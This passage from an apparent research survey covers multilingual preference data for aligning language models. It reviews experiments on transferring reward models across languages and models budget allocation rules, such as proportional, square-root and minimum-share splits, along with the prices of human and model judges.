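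They also machine-translated the English ratings data and trained reward models on the result. The table shows how often the chosen summary beat an ordinary one, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge:

| Language of the summaries | Ratings in the same language | English ratings | English ratings, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 47.9% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 63.3% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 64.9% |
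| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 53.1% |

Training on English ratings always worked better than training on ratings in the language itself. But there were 14,031 English ratings, compared with 7,679 to 8,741 in each of the other languages. Wu and colleagues also mention that the English annotators may have been better or more numerous.

Their other explanation is that a reward model picks up quirks of its training language, such as giving higher scores to certain words. A model writing in that language can exploit the quirk, while a model writing in another language rarely uses those words. Their test only weakly supported this explanation. Word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model worked in its own language, and 63% when it worked in another.

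Human judges did not confirm the advantage of English. In Spanish, they preferred the summary chosen with Spanish ratings over an ordinary summary 69.0% of the time, and the one chosen with English ratings 67.4% of the time. In dialogue, the rates were 56.4% and 52.0%. With only 100 prompts per test, these gaps could easily be due to chance. The human tests covered only English and Spanish.

The best source language also depended on how the reward model was used. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vietnamese ratings produced the worst reward model for choosing among German summaries, but narrowly the best one for reinforcement learning in German.

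Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model on German and English ratings together. In best-of-n, it averaged 63.4% across the six languages, compared with 63.2% for the model trained on English alone. This is one of the few direct tests of adding human judgements in a second language, and the gain was very small. The test covers only one task and one pair of closely related languages.

### English pairs against translated copies

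Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, kept the amount of data equal. They took 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into four languages and trained a separate reward model on each version. The table shows accuracy on a translated version of RewardBench for the models built on Llama 3.2 3B. In each cell, the first figure is for training on translated pairs and the second for training on the English originals:

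| Test language | All items | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% / 79.3% | 79.1% / 86.3% | 65.5% / 72.4% |
| Italian | 73.0% / 79.0% | 75.4% / 83.0% | 65.7% / 75.1% |
| Korean | 67.3% / 71.6% | 69.6% / 69.8% | 60.1% / 73.0% |
| Chinese | 65.6% / 70.2% | 68.7% / 54.7% | 52.6% / 79.3% |

Training on English gave the best overall score in every language. In Chinese, though, its lead came from the reasoning items, which include a lot of code. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained model scored 14 points lower and was not far above chance. A second set of reward models, built on Qwen2.5 3B, showed the same pattern, with an 11-point deficit on Chinese chat. A developer building a Chinese chatbot would care more about the chat score than the average.

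Hong and colleagues found that training on English changed the model's internal representations least. When given the same passage in five languages, the English-trained reward models kept their representations of the five versions about as distinct as before training, while the Korean-trained models' representations became much more alike. Hong and colleagues argue that this loss of detail explains the Korean-trained models' lower accuracy.

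They then used the reward models to label answers by Qwen2.5 7B and trained it on those labels with DPO. A model judge compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's to measure win rates. The largest gain from using the English reward model was 9.3 points, in Spanish. The English reward model tied with the target-language one in Chinese and did better in the other three languages.

These results are a good reason not to translate English pairs just to train a reward model. But the Korean pairs were themselves translated from English, with judgements made on the English originals, so the results give little reason to stop collecting judgements from Korean speakers.

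### When languages interfere

In *CONGRAD*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the preference pairs that cause interference between languages. Each pair pushes a model's parameters in some direction, called a gradient. Two languages conflict if their average gradients have a negative dot product, meaning that they point in partly opposite directions.

In an invented example with only two parameters, Korean pairs push by (1, 2) and Spanish pairs by (2, −2). The dot product is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−2) = −2, so they conflict. The method removes the part of the Korean gradient that opposes the Spanish one:

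(1, 2) − (−2/8) × (2, −2) = (1.5, 1.5)

The 8 is the squared length of the Spanish gradient. The new Korean gradient has a dot product of 0 with the Spanish one, so the two no longer conflict. The method repeats this for every pair of languages and adds up the results. It then keeps the half of each language's preference pairs whose own gradients are closest to that total.

Li and colleagues tested this filter on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B in ten languages, using preference pairs that the models generated and scored themselves. They report that it worked better than other filters, including in languages outside the training data. But most of the filters they tried worked better than no filtering, so some of the gain probably comes from dropping poor pairs of any kind.

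The method could also discard useful pairs. A pair that trains a model to use Korean levels of politeness may push the model in an unusual direction because no other language in the mix requires them.

Interference can also affect only one task. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested models on tasks such as retrieval and deciding when to use a tool. Training on English retrieval data cut accuracy on Tamil retrieval from 93.7% to 67.0%, while English accuracy changed by no more than three points. English data for other tasks greatly improved Tamil results, raising mathematics from 55.7% to 84.3% without any Tamil examples of that task. An average over tasks could have hidden the damage to retrieval.

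### Choosing languages during training

A fixed mixture treats every question alike, but a model may know more about a Chinese custom in Chinese and more about algebra in English. Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, let the training process choose. Their method, LRPO, has the model answer each question several times in different languages:

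1. A router looks up a score for each language, based on the question's topic and any region it concerns.
2. Some answers stay in the language of the question. The router picks languages for the rest, favouring those with higher scores.
3. Each answer earns a reward for how closely its meaning matches a reference answer. An answer in the wrong language earns nothing.
4. GRPO trains the model on the differences in reward within the group.
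5. Every few steps, the router moves each language's score towards the average reward that its answers earned.

The router picks each language with probability proportional to exp(score / τ), where τ starts at 1 and falls to as low as 0.3. This makes it explore early in training and later concentrate on the languages that have worked. If Chinese scores 0.3 higher than French and there are no other options, the router picks Chinese 57% of the time at first and 73% once τ reaches 0.3.

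Similarity scores are higher for some language pairs than others, even when the answers mean the same thing. Guo and colleagues therefore measured these differences on translated answers beforehand and corrected the rewards for them.

In one case, the model answered a Japanese question about the home city of the fashion house Ferragamo with Rome in Japanese and English, but gave the correct answer, Florence, in French. Ordinary GRPO would have used only Japanese answers to that question.

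The training data had 4,885 examples in 14 languages from two human preference datasets, one of them HelpSteer3-Preference. Average scores for Qwen2.5 1.5B over five benchmarks were:

| Languages of the answers | All languages | Languages in training | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.6 | 32.9 | 18.5 |
| Question's language only | 30.4 | 35.1 | 19.4 |
| 75% question's language, 25% English | 31.8 | 37.5 | 18.6 |
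| 25% question's language, 75% English | 31.9 | 37.7 | 19.1 |
| 25% question's language, the rest spread evenly | 31.4 | 37.0 | 18.6 |
| Learned router | 32.2 | 37.9 | 19.1 |

Mixing languages helped, but the router beat a simple mix with English by only 0.3 points. It beat ordinary GRPO by just 0.1 points on Llama 3.2 1B and 0.2 points on Gemma 3 4B. For languages not included in training, using the question's language alone worked best.

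The gain on Qwen also depended on a preliminary step that taught the model to answer in a requested language. Without it, LRPO averaged 30.44, almost the same as GRPO's 30.42, and a fixed mix did slightly better at 30.76. The idea is promising, but these results only weakly support building a router, since a fixed share of English answers does nearly as well.

### Newer models and checkable answers

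Zhang and colleagues come closest to a newer test of mixing languages with DPO in their CroCo experiments. They trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs in one language at a time and on pairs from seven languages together. Benchmark scores rose by an average of 0.7 points with separate training and 0.4 with joint training. Excluding Italian, whose results were erratic, the average gain was 0.2 points with separate training and 0.7 with joint training. The joint model also gained 0.2 to 0.5 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not among the training languages. The effects are small, but one jointly trained model is much easier to maintain than seven separate ones.

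Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, covered far more combinations, though without preference data. They trained nine models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on puzzles whose answers a program can check. Each model had a separate run in each of 11 languages and one run in all 11. Every run used 32,000 prompts, so the multilingual run had about 2,900 per language. Average gains on new examples of the same puzzles, in percentage points, included:

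| Test language | Trained in that language | Trained in English | Trained in 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 23.2 |
| Russian | 26.9 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.7 |

Training in English produced most of the available gain in French but only about half in Swahili. Training in Spanish improved French more than training in English did, and came within one point of training in French itself.

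Some severe failures were not visible in the average scores. Several Qwen3 models trained only in Swahili or Telugu got much worse at unfamiliar tasks with English content, while keeping their ability in the training language. Many models also got worse at hard mathematics when training included no English prompts. Mixing in other languages prevented the first problem but only partly prevented the second. Dobler and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of the more unusual results may not recur.

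### Why the results differ

Training in a particular language made no visible difference with RLOO in Dang and colleagues' test, but it made a large difference on puzzles in Swahili and Telugu. Aya 23 8B, the model Dang and colleagues used, had already been trained in all 23 of their test languages, which don't include Swahili or Telugu. The tasks also differ. A chatbot can learn to give fuller answers in English and do the same in Greek, but it has to understand Swahili to solve a puzzle in Swahili. Relying on transfer from a few languages is therefore safer for languages that a model already handles well.

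Results also differ on how well English preference data transfers to other languages. Reward models trained on English did well on summaries and translated benchmarks, but training on a small set of English pairs made MENLO's judge worse. English pairs can teach a judge little about what sounds native or fits local life elsewhere. Wu and colleagues expect less transfer on culture-specific tasks, where a good answer in one country may be a poor one in another.

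Online training beat DPO in Dang and colleagues' experiment, but an online version of DPO brought no benefit when Zhang and colleagues tried it in Danish. The source of the answers may explain the difference. Dang and colleagues' DPO pairs came from other models, so their online method, RLOO, was also the only one that trained on the model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues used the model's own answers in both the online and offline versions of DPO. The advantage that Dang and colleagues credit to online training could therefore come partly from using the model's own answers. The Danish test was small, however, and used benchmarks instead of open-ended answers.

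All these experiments used fairly small models, mostly with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models usually work well in more languages, which might make transfer easier and extra languages less necessary, but that is a guess.

None of these experiments trained reward models on equal numbers of native speakers' judgements in one, five and twenty languages and then asked speakers to compare the results. Community Alignment already has enough comparisons to do this with up to five languages.

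## Dividing a fixed budget among languages

Cross-lingual transfer can reduce the number of judgements a language needs, but a developer with a fixed budget still has to decide how many to collect in each language. An allocation rule is a formula for making that decision. The best rule depends mainly on what the developer wants to achieve.

### Average quality, the worst-served language and inequality

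A developer could aim for the highest average quality, the best result in the worst-served language, or the least inequality between languages. These aims often conflict, and the average itself depends on whether each speaker or each language is given equal weight.

*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) lists 23 languages used in India, with the number of people who speak each as a first, second or third language. Hindi has 692 million speakers, or 44% of the total, and Bodo has 1.6 million, or 0.1%. A one-point gain in Hindi therefore raises the average score over speakers more than raising Bodo from 0 to 100 does, whereas an average over languages gives the two languages equal weight.

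Dividing the budget to raise performance in whichever language the model handles worst protects speakers of languages such as Bodo, but one difficult language can then take up most of the money. If the model that writes the candidate responses barely knows Bodo, raters will be choosing between poor responses no matter how many judgements the developer buys.

Khanuja and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when every language gets the same score and approaches 1 when only one of many languages scores above zero. Two languages with scores of 80 and 60 have a Gini coefficient of 0.07. If the first score drops to 62, the coefficient falls below 0.01, although nobody is better off. Adding a language that scores zero raises the coefficient, so a developer could also lower it by dropping the worst language. The Gini coefficient is therefore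 a poor target by itself, and Khanuja and colleagues combine it with an average.

### Four rules applied to HelpSteer3-Preference

The simplest rules are to divide judgements in proportion to use or to give every language the same number. A developer can also guarantee each language a minimum and divide the rest in proportion to use.

Another compromise raises each language's share of use to a power τ (tau) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

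new share = (share of use)^τ / sum of (share of use)^τ over all languages

Setting τ to 1 divides the budget in proportion to use, and setting it to 0 divides it equally. A value of 0.5 takes the square root of each share, which roughly halves the imbalance on a logarithmic scale. Khanuja and colleagues take the same formula from earlier work and apply it to numbers of speakers to set each language's weight in an average.

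HelpSteer3-Preference divided its 8,063 multilingual samples in proportion to the languages of ShareGPT. Other rules would have given approximately these numbers:

| Language | Proportional (actual) | Minimum of 300 | Square root | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2,435 | 2,285 | 1,330 | 620 |
| Korean | 840 | 785 | 780 | 620 |
| Japanese | 565 | 530 | 640 | 620 |
| Italian | 420 | 395 | 550 | 620 |
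| Dutch | 195 | 300 | 375 | 620 |
| Indonesian | 170 | 300 | 350 | 620 |

Under the square-root rule, Chinese would have 3.8 times as many samples as Indonesian, instead of 14 times. Chinese would lose about 1,100 samples, Korean, French and Spanish would lose about 150 combined, and the other nine languages would all gain. The 300-sample minimum would take far fewer samples from Chinese, but it would also move some from mid-sized languages such as Italian to the smallest ones.

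Raising each language's share to any positive power leaves Arabic, Hindi and Swahili with nothing, because their shares started at zero. Only an equal split or a minimum share would give them part of the budget, and only if the developer included them in the list of languages.

A developer can avoid this problem by using numbers of speakers instead of records of chatbot use. Dividing 10,000 judgements among the 23 languages in India in proportion to their speakers would give Hindi about 4,400 and Bodo 10, which is too few to be useful for almost any purpose. Dividing them in proportion to the square root of the number of speakers would give Hindi about 1,800 and Bodo 90, and an equal split would give each language 435.

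### Accounting for error and price

The rules so far ignore two things: how quickly extra judgements reduce errors and what each judgement costs. A simple model includes both. Suppose the error in a language falls with the number of judgements n as:

error = a × n^(−b)

Here a is the initial error, and b is how quickly it falls. Each language has a weight w, such as its share of speakers, and a price c per judgement. The developer wants to minimise the total weighted error, the sum of w × a × n^(−b), while keeping total spending, the sum of c × n, within the budget.

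At the best split, the last dollar spent must reduce the weighted error equally in every language. Otherwise, moving a dollar from one language to another would help. One more judgement reduces the weighted error by about w × a × b × n^(−b−1), so one more dollar reduces it by that amount divided by c. Setting this equal across languages and solving for n gives:

n is proportional to (w × a / c)^(1/(1 + b))

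Languages with more speakers or larger errors get more judgements, and languages whose judgements cost more get fewer. Suppose two languages have 90% and 10% of the speakers, with the same a and the same price per judgement. If b is 0.5, the exponent is 2/3. The weights are in a ratio of 9 to 1, and 9^(2/3) is about 4.3, so the larger language gets about 81% of the judgements and the smaller one gets 19%.

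If judgements in the smaller language cost twice as much, the ratio becomes 18^(2/3), or about 6.9, and the judgements are split 87 to 13. The smaller language gets fewer judgements but a larger share of the budget, 23% instead of 19%.

The next table sets a at 3 and divides 1,000 equally priced judgements by different rules. These numbers are invented too:

| Rule | Judgements | Error in larger language | Error in smaller language | Average over speakers |
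|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 and 100 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 12.0% |
| Lowest average error | 812 and 188 | 10.5% | 21.9% | 11.7% |
| Square root | 750 and 250 | 11.0% | 19.0% | 11.8% |
| Equal | 500 and 500 | 13.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% |

Moving from the proportional split to the square-root split reduces the smaller language's error by 11 points and raises the larger language's by only one. The average error barely changes among the first three rules, so a developer who cares mostly about the average can still help the smaller language considerably. An equal split raises the average error noticeably more.

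The square-root rule is exactly optimal when b is 1 and the languages have the same a and c. For measurement, b is 1 because the squared sampling error of a win rate is proportional to 1/n. If b is close to 0, extra judgements help little in any language, and the best split for the average is close to proportional.

The value of a also depends on the raters, since a project needs more judgements for the same precision when raters make random mistakes. A developer rarely knows a or b in advance and would have to estimate them from a pilot in each language.

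### What transfer changes

The formula treats each language as separate. Suppose instead that a judgement in either of the two languages is worth a fraction t of a judgement in the other. The smaller language then has its own judgements plus t times those of the larger one, and the larger language benefits in the same way. With the same weights, equal prices and b at 0.5, the split with the lowest average error becomes:

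| Value of a judgement in the other language | Larger language | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.23 or more | 100% | 0% |

Transfer moves money away from the smaller language, because judgements in the larger one now help both. The smaller language's error still falls slightly, from 21.9% without transfer to 20.0% when t is 0.2. But an equal split would reduce it to 12.2%, so transfer doesn't remove the conflict between lowering the average error and helping the worst-off language.

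A single value of t is also unrealistic, since some kinds of judgement transfer much better than others. For judgements about Bodo idiom or a local office, the first row of the table probably applies. A developer could therefore collect general judgements in a few languages and spend the rest of the budget on local questions in every language.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other, or stronger from one particular language. A language that helps many others should get more judgements than its own speakers alone would justify. Finding such a language requires experiments, because the formula can't identify it.

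### One, three or eight languages

Most experiments on dividing annotation budgets concern tasks with right answers, such as finding a name in a sentence. Their results are only indirect evidence about preference judgements, because two people can prefer different responses without either being wrong.

Debnath, Rajabi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards More Equitable Question Answering Systems*, tested three ways to divide 4,500 examples. Their task was to find the answer to a question in a passage. The model, multilingual BERT, is small and old by current standards. It first learned from an English dataset and machine translations of it, and then from the new examples. The scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, out of 100:

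| New examples | Average, excluding English | Gap between best and worst language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 30.2 |
| Up to 4,500 in one language | 72.3 | 17.1 |
| 1,500 in each of three | 74.5 | 18.6 |
| 500 in each of eight | 78.7 | 11.1 |

Splitting the budget equally across all the languages gave the highest average and the smallest gap. The model scored 80.0 on Bengali when it trained on 500 examples in each language and 77.7 when it trained on Bengali examples alone, so the other languages' examples evidently helped.

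Five hundred examples in each of eight languages add up to only 4,000. The other 500 seem to be in Korean, which Debnath and colleagues left out of the results because of a text-encoding problem.

For the one-language and three-language splits, each language's score is an average over seven runs with different languages, and the gap is calculated from these averages. Averaging hides some of the unevenness, because a language that does badly in one run may do well in another. In the three-language split, Telugu averaged 62.9 with a standard deviation of 13 points between runs, so leaving a language out can be much worse for its speakers than the table suggests.

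The same paper allows a rough estimate of b. Without the translated data, the average rose from 64.2 with 10 examples per language to 76.7 with 500, while training on the full dataset gave 80.8. The gap to the full-data score fell from 16.6 points to 4.1 as the number of examples grew fiftyfold, which makes b about 0.36. With this value, the split in the earlier two-language illustration would change from 81/19 to 83/17. The estimate includes transfer between languages, since they all got more examples at once, and b could be different for preference judgements.

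Debnath and colleagues also consider another way to divide the original dataset's budget. The dataset has about 87,000 examples, 50,000 for training in nine languages and 37,000 for testing. With 500 training and 4,000 test examples per language, the same total would cover 19 languages. They expect an average score of about 78 across the 19, compared with about 74 if ten of them relied on transfer.

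In that plan, almost nine tenths of the money goes to testing. A preference project also has to divide its budget between training and testing, because judgements used to train a reward model can't also be used to test it independently. If the project spreads its training data thinly across languages, it still needs enough money to test each one.

### When one language runs out of data

A developer with no budget for the target language must decide which other languages to train on, which is a slightly different question. *Budget-Xfer* (Idris, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) studied this for Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili. Both of its tasks, finding names and classifying sentiment, have right answers, and the models had no training examples in the target language.

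One experiment compared using the whole budget on the most similar source language with dividing it among five languages. Across two tasks, the single-source strategy averaged 0.472 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the five-language strategies averaged 0.572. But the most similar language often had too little data to use up the budget, so the single-source runs used only 57% of it on average, while the five-language runs used all of it.

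This weakens the experiment's main comparison, which was supposed to hold the amount of data constant. In Swahili sentiment, the single source, Hausa, had enough examples to fill the budget, and it scored 0.553, beating all the five-language strategies. A project that commissions new judgements would face the equivalent limit if it ran out of raters.

After Idris and colleagues had chosen five languages, it made no significant difference whether they divided the budget equally or in proportion to each language's similarity to the target. Choosing the languages at random gave the main model higher average scores for finding names, while choosing similar ones gave higher scores for sentiment. These differences weren't statistically significant either, but each comparison used only nine pairs of runs. For sentiment with the smaller budget, the gap between similar and random languages was eight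 points, which could matter in practice if it is real.

Increasing the budget changed the scores by about one point or less. For these tasks and models, 5,000 to 10,000 examples in other languages seem to provide most of the benefit, and further money would probably be better spent on data in Hausa, Yoruba or Swahili itself.

### Letting a formula or a model choose

Khanuja and colleagues replace the choice between fixed rules with a calculation. Their tasks are finding names, tagging parts of speech, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions, all with right answers. The procedure is:

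1. Train a model on different numbers of examples in each source language and test it in every target language.
2. Fit a power-law curve to each combination of source and target, to predict the score from the number of examples.
3. For each source language, calculate how much one more example would raise the speaker-weighted average and lower the Gini coefficient across the targets.
4. Give the next example to the language with the largest total of these two gains, and repeat until the budget runs out.

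Suppose one more batch in Hindi would raise the average by 0.004 but raise the Gini coefficient by 0.001, for a total gain of 0.003. A batch in Odia would raise the average by 0.001 and lower the Gini coefficient by 0.004, for a total gain of 0.005, so under the rule the next batch goes to Odia.

This method handles transfer well because it counts the benefit each language brings to the others. It also makes the developer's priorities visible. Weighting the two gains equally is arbitrary, but Khanuja and colleagues say users can change the weights.

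The method needs many measurements before it can save any money. Thirteen languages would require 169 curves, each based on several training runs. Each curve also describes only one source language, so it can't by itself show whether a second would add something new or repeat what the model learned from the first.

Active learning avoids fitting curves in advance. The model looks at unlabelled examples, and annotators label those it is least confident about. Moniz, Patra and Gormley (2022), in *On Efficiently Acquiring Annotations for Multilingual Models*, tried this with up to five languages per task. They compared splitting the budget among separate models, one per language, with training one joint model on all the languages:

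| Task | Separate models | Joint model | Joint model with active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 75.1 | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| Classifying reviews as positive or negative | 67.7 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| Analysing sentence structure | 78.0 | 77.8 | 79.7 |

For the first two tasks, the joint model accounted for most of the gain. Active learning added between 0.2 and 1.9 points.

In the name-finding task, the model at first selected more English data than random sampling would have. It later selected more Spanish and German, where its score was further from what full training would give. The budget therefore shifted towards the languages in which the model was weaker, without a rule requiring it.

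Moniz and colleagues also tried spending the whole budget on one language, and found that a poor choice of language can lower scores considerably. For sentence structure, using only English gave an average of 76.4 across the five languages on an easier version of the score, while using only Japanese gave 44.3.

Active learning is harder for preferences than for these tasks, which all have right answers. A model may be uncertain which of two Korean greetings is better because Koreans disagree, and the budget could then be spent on judgements that won't settle the question. The model could also be confident but wrong about what suits a Brazilian office, so that no judgements are collected there. And if the same level of confidence corresponds to different accuracy in different languages, the budget may go to the wrong ones.

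### Choosing whose preferences to ask about

In an October 2026 experiment on preferences, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, divide a budget among people, each represented by a written profile, or persona. In their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), a model predicts every persona's preferences, and the budget pays for human verdicts on some of the comparisons.

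The method first measures how well the labels represent each person, using the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. If the model gives response A a 70% chance, the loss is 0.3², or 0.09, if the person picks A, and 0.7², or 0.49, if they pick B. A human verdict on a comparison reduces its loss to zero. A person's utility is 1 minus their average loss.

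The loss is unknown until a comparison is labelled, so WAPA estimates it with three stronger models. If their average probability for A is 30%, the expected loss of the first model's 70% prediction for A is 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.49, or 0.37. If their average is 80%, the expected loss is 0.17. The method therefore favours comparisons where the stronger models' predictions contradict the first model's.

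It then multiplies the expected gain by two priorities:

value of a query ≈ expected gain × weight × (utility + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The weight lets a developer favour a chosen group. The last part favours people whom the labels represent poorly, more strongly as ρ (rho) falls. At ρ = 1 it has no effect. At ρ = −5, a query about someone with a utility of 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as an equally useful query about someone at 0.85. The second query still comes first if that person belongs to a group with double weight.

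WAPA repeatedly picks the most valuable query and updates that person's utility. Ding and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible estimated total. It doesn't guarantee the best real result, because the estimates can be wrong.

They tested the method on personas grouped by region. For the African collection, with human verdicts on 20% of comparisons, the average utilities were:

| Method | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Chosen group |
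|---|---|---|---|
| No human verdicts | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Random queries | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| WAPA, no priorities | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| WAPA, both priorities | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Best possible with both priorities | 96.7% | 95.1% | 99.6% |

Choosing the queries well helped everyone, even without any priorities. Favouring a group, here a random tenth of the personas, raised its utility by another four points and lowered the utility of the rest only slightly. Prioritising the worst represented had much less effect. When this was the only priority, it raised the bottom tenth's utility by at most 0.3 points across the four main collections.

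The priorities mattered even less after training. Models trained on the mixed labels recovered 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought. But when Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the priorities in two collections, no measure differed by more than 0.13 points on new comparisons for the same personas. Which personas receive more accurate labels may therefore make little difference to the finished model, at least when they all share one model and one language.

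In a small human evaluation, 13 raters ranked responses by how well they suited the personas. WAPA's average rank was almost the same as that of a model trained on all the true labels, but that model came first more often, 38% of the time against 27% for WAPA.

The "human" verdicts in the main experiment were existing dataset labels based on synthetic preferences. The personas represent regions, so the results don't show how to divide a budget between Swahili and French. The formula could be applied to languages instead of people, with the utility measuring how well machine labels match the judgements of each language's speakers. But if all the models make the same mistake in Odia, the estimated gain from asking an Odia speaker will be small, and the money will go to other languages. A random sample of human judgements in every language would help expose such mistakes.

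### The price of human and model judgements

Any such mixture depends on how much cheaper models are than human judges. Watts and colleagues paid about 12 US cents for each human judgement in Pariksha, or 36 cents for a comparison with three workers. For model judges, Mahmood and colleagues estimate that adding Japanese, Spanish and Swahili to their study of how judges' rankings change between languages cost 54.93 dollars, based on the amount of text processed and public list prices.

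Three of the study's eight languages should account for three eighths of its 7,920 runs, or 2,970. That makes about 1.8 cents per judgement:

| Judgement | Approximate price | Number for 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.8 cents | 54,000 |
| One Pariksha worker | 12 cents | 8,300 |
| Three Pariksha workers | 36 cents | 2,800 |

Pariksha's workers compared two short answers, while the models graded software and processed nearly 11,000 tokens per run. At the same average price per token, a 2,000-token comparison would cost about a third of a cent, or around a hundredth of the cost of paying three workers. The figure of 1.8 cents per run is an average over six models with different prices, and the human figure covers only wages.

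A cheap judgement can still be poor value if it is often wrong. Suppose Pariksha's workers made random mistakes on 20% of comparisons. They would need 2.8 judgements, costing about 33 cents, to provide as much information as one error-free judgement, according to the formula for random noise. At 1.8 cents per judgement, a model could be wrong 38% of the time before the same information cost more from the model than from the workers.

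That calculation favours model judges only if their mistakes are random. If a model always rates long answers higher in Marathi, another 50,000 of its judgements will have the same bias. Human judgements are then worth paying for because they can reveal that bias.

A mixed design keeps much of the saving. For 1,000 comparisons in one language, three workers could judge 200 and a model the other 800 for about 87 dollars, compared with 360 dollars if the workers judged all 1,000. It is unknown whether the mixture works as well in Odia as it did for the English-language personas.

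Price differences between languages also affect the split. A model judge costs roughly the same in Hindi and Swahili, though some scripts need more tokens for the same text. Human judgements can cost many times more in one language than in another. Dividing the budget to maximise the average will therefore mean fewer human judgements in languages where raters are expensive, even if the model judge is least reliable there.

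### The case for a minimum

A minimum would limit that effect. In its Minimum Viable Dataset project, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which promotes a multilingual internet, has considered what a minimum should contain. According to its web page, *Towards an equitable cultural and linguistic representation and participation*, the project aims to create several tiers of dataset, with criteria that depend on real uses.

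*MVD Progression Roadmap* (McNulty, 2026), a proposal to the project's working group in April 2026, shows how this might work. It has three tiers: search, responsive tools such as translation and speech recognition, and generative AI. A community would choose a tier, see the minimum requirements for data, governance and cultural quality, and work out what it lacked. Preference judgements would fit best in the third tier, which includes fine-tuning language models.

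By late May, the group had not settled what the tiers meant. Vergnolle (2026), in *Please review MVD Final Report v4 by 03 June 2026*, asked members whether the tiers assessed a language's current situation or set minimum thresholds for particular AI capabilities. The difference matters for budgets because a funder can't work out how many judgements to buy from a description of Bodo's current situation.

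The announcement of the finished report, CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, describes a flexible framework that lets communities set their own goals. It says that every language deserves a path into the AI era and that translation isn't the same as representation. Both points support setting a minimum amount of locally produced data in each language, but the announcement gives no number and doesn't mention preference judgements.

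The framework is therefore a reasonable argument for having a minimum, but a weak guide to how large it should be. It does suggest a sensible way to choose the minimum, based on what the data is for. If the purpose is to estimate how often speakers of a language prefer one model to another, 100 judgements give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and 400 give about five. Training a reward model from scratch in that language would take far more judgements.

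A minimum of 400 samples per language would have fit within the budget of HelpSteer3-Preference. It would have raised Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian to 400 each, cut Italian and Portuguese slightly to 400, and left Chinese with about 2,140. Applying the same minimum to MENLO's 47 varieties would require 18,800 pairs, nearly three times as many as the dataset has. With 8,063 samples, a developer could give 400 to at most 20 languages.

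Each language also has costs that don't depend on the number of comparisons, such as translating guidelines and finding and training raters. Suppose these come to 1,000 dollars per language, each comparison costs 36 cents, and the budget is 10,000 dollars. Five languages could have about 2,800 comparisons each, but nine could have only about 310, and a tenth would leave no money for comparisons. Splitting the budget equally among as many languages as possible can therefore leave every language with too few comparisons to be useful.

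CODI also treats community ownership and consent as part of readiness, and none of the formulas include them. Speakers of a small language may prefer to start with a dictionary or a search tool. A developer who reserves 400 preference judgements for them would then be funding its own priority instead of theirs.
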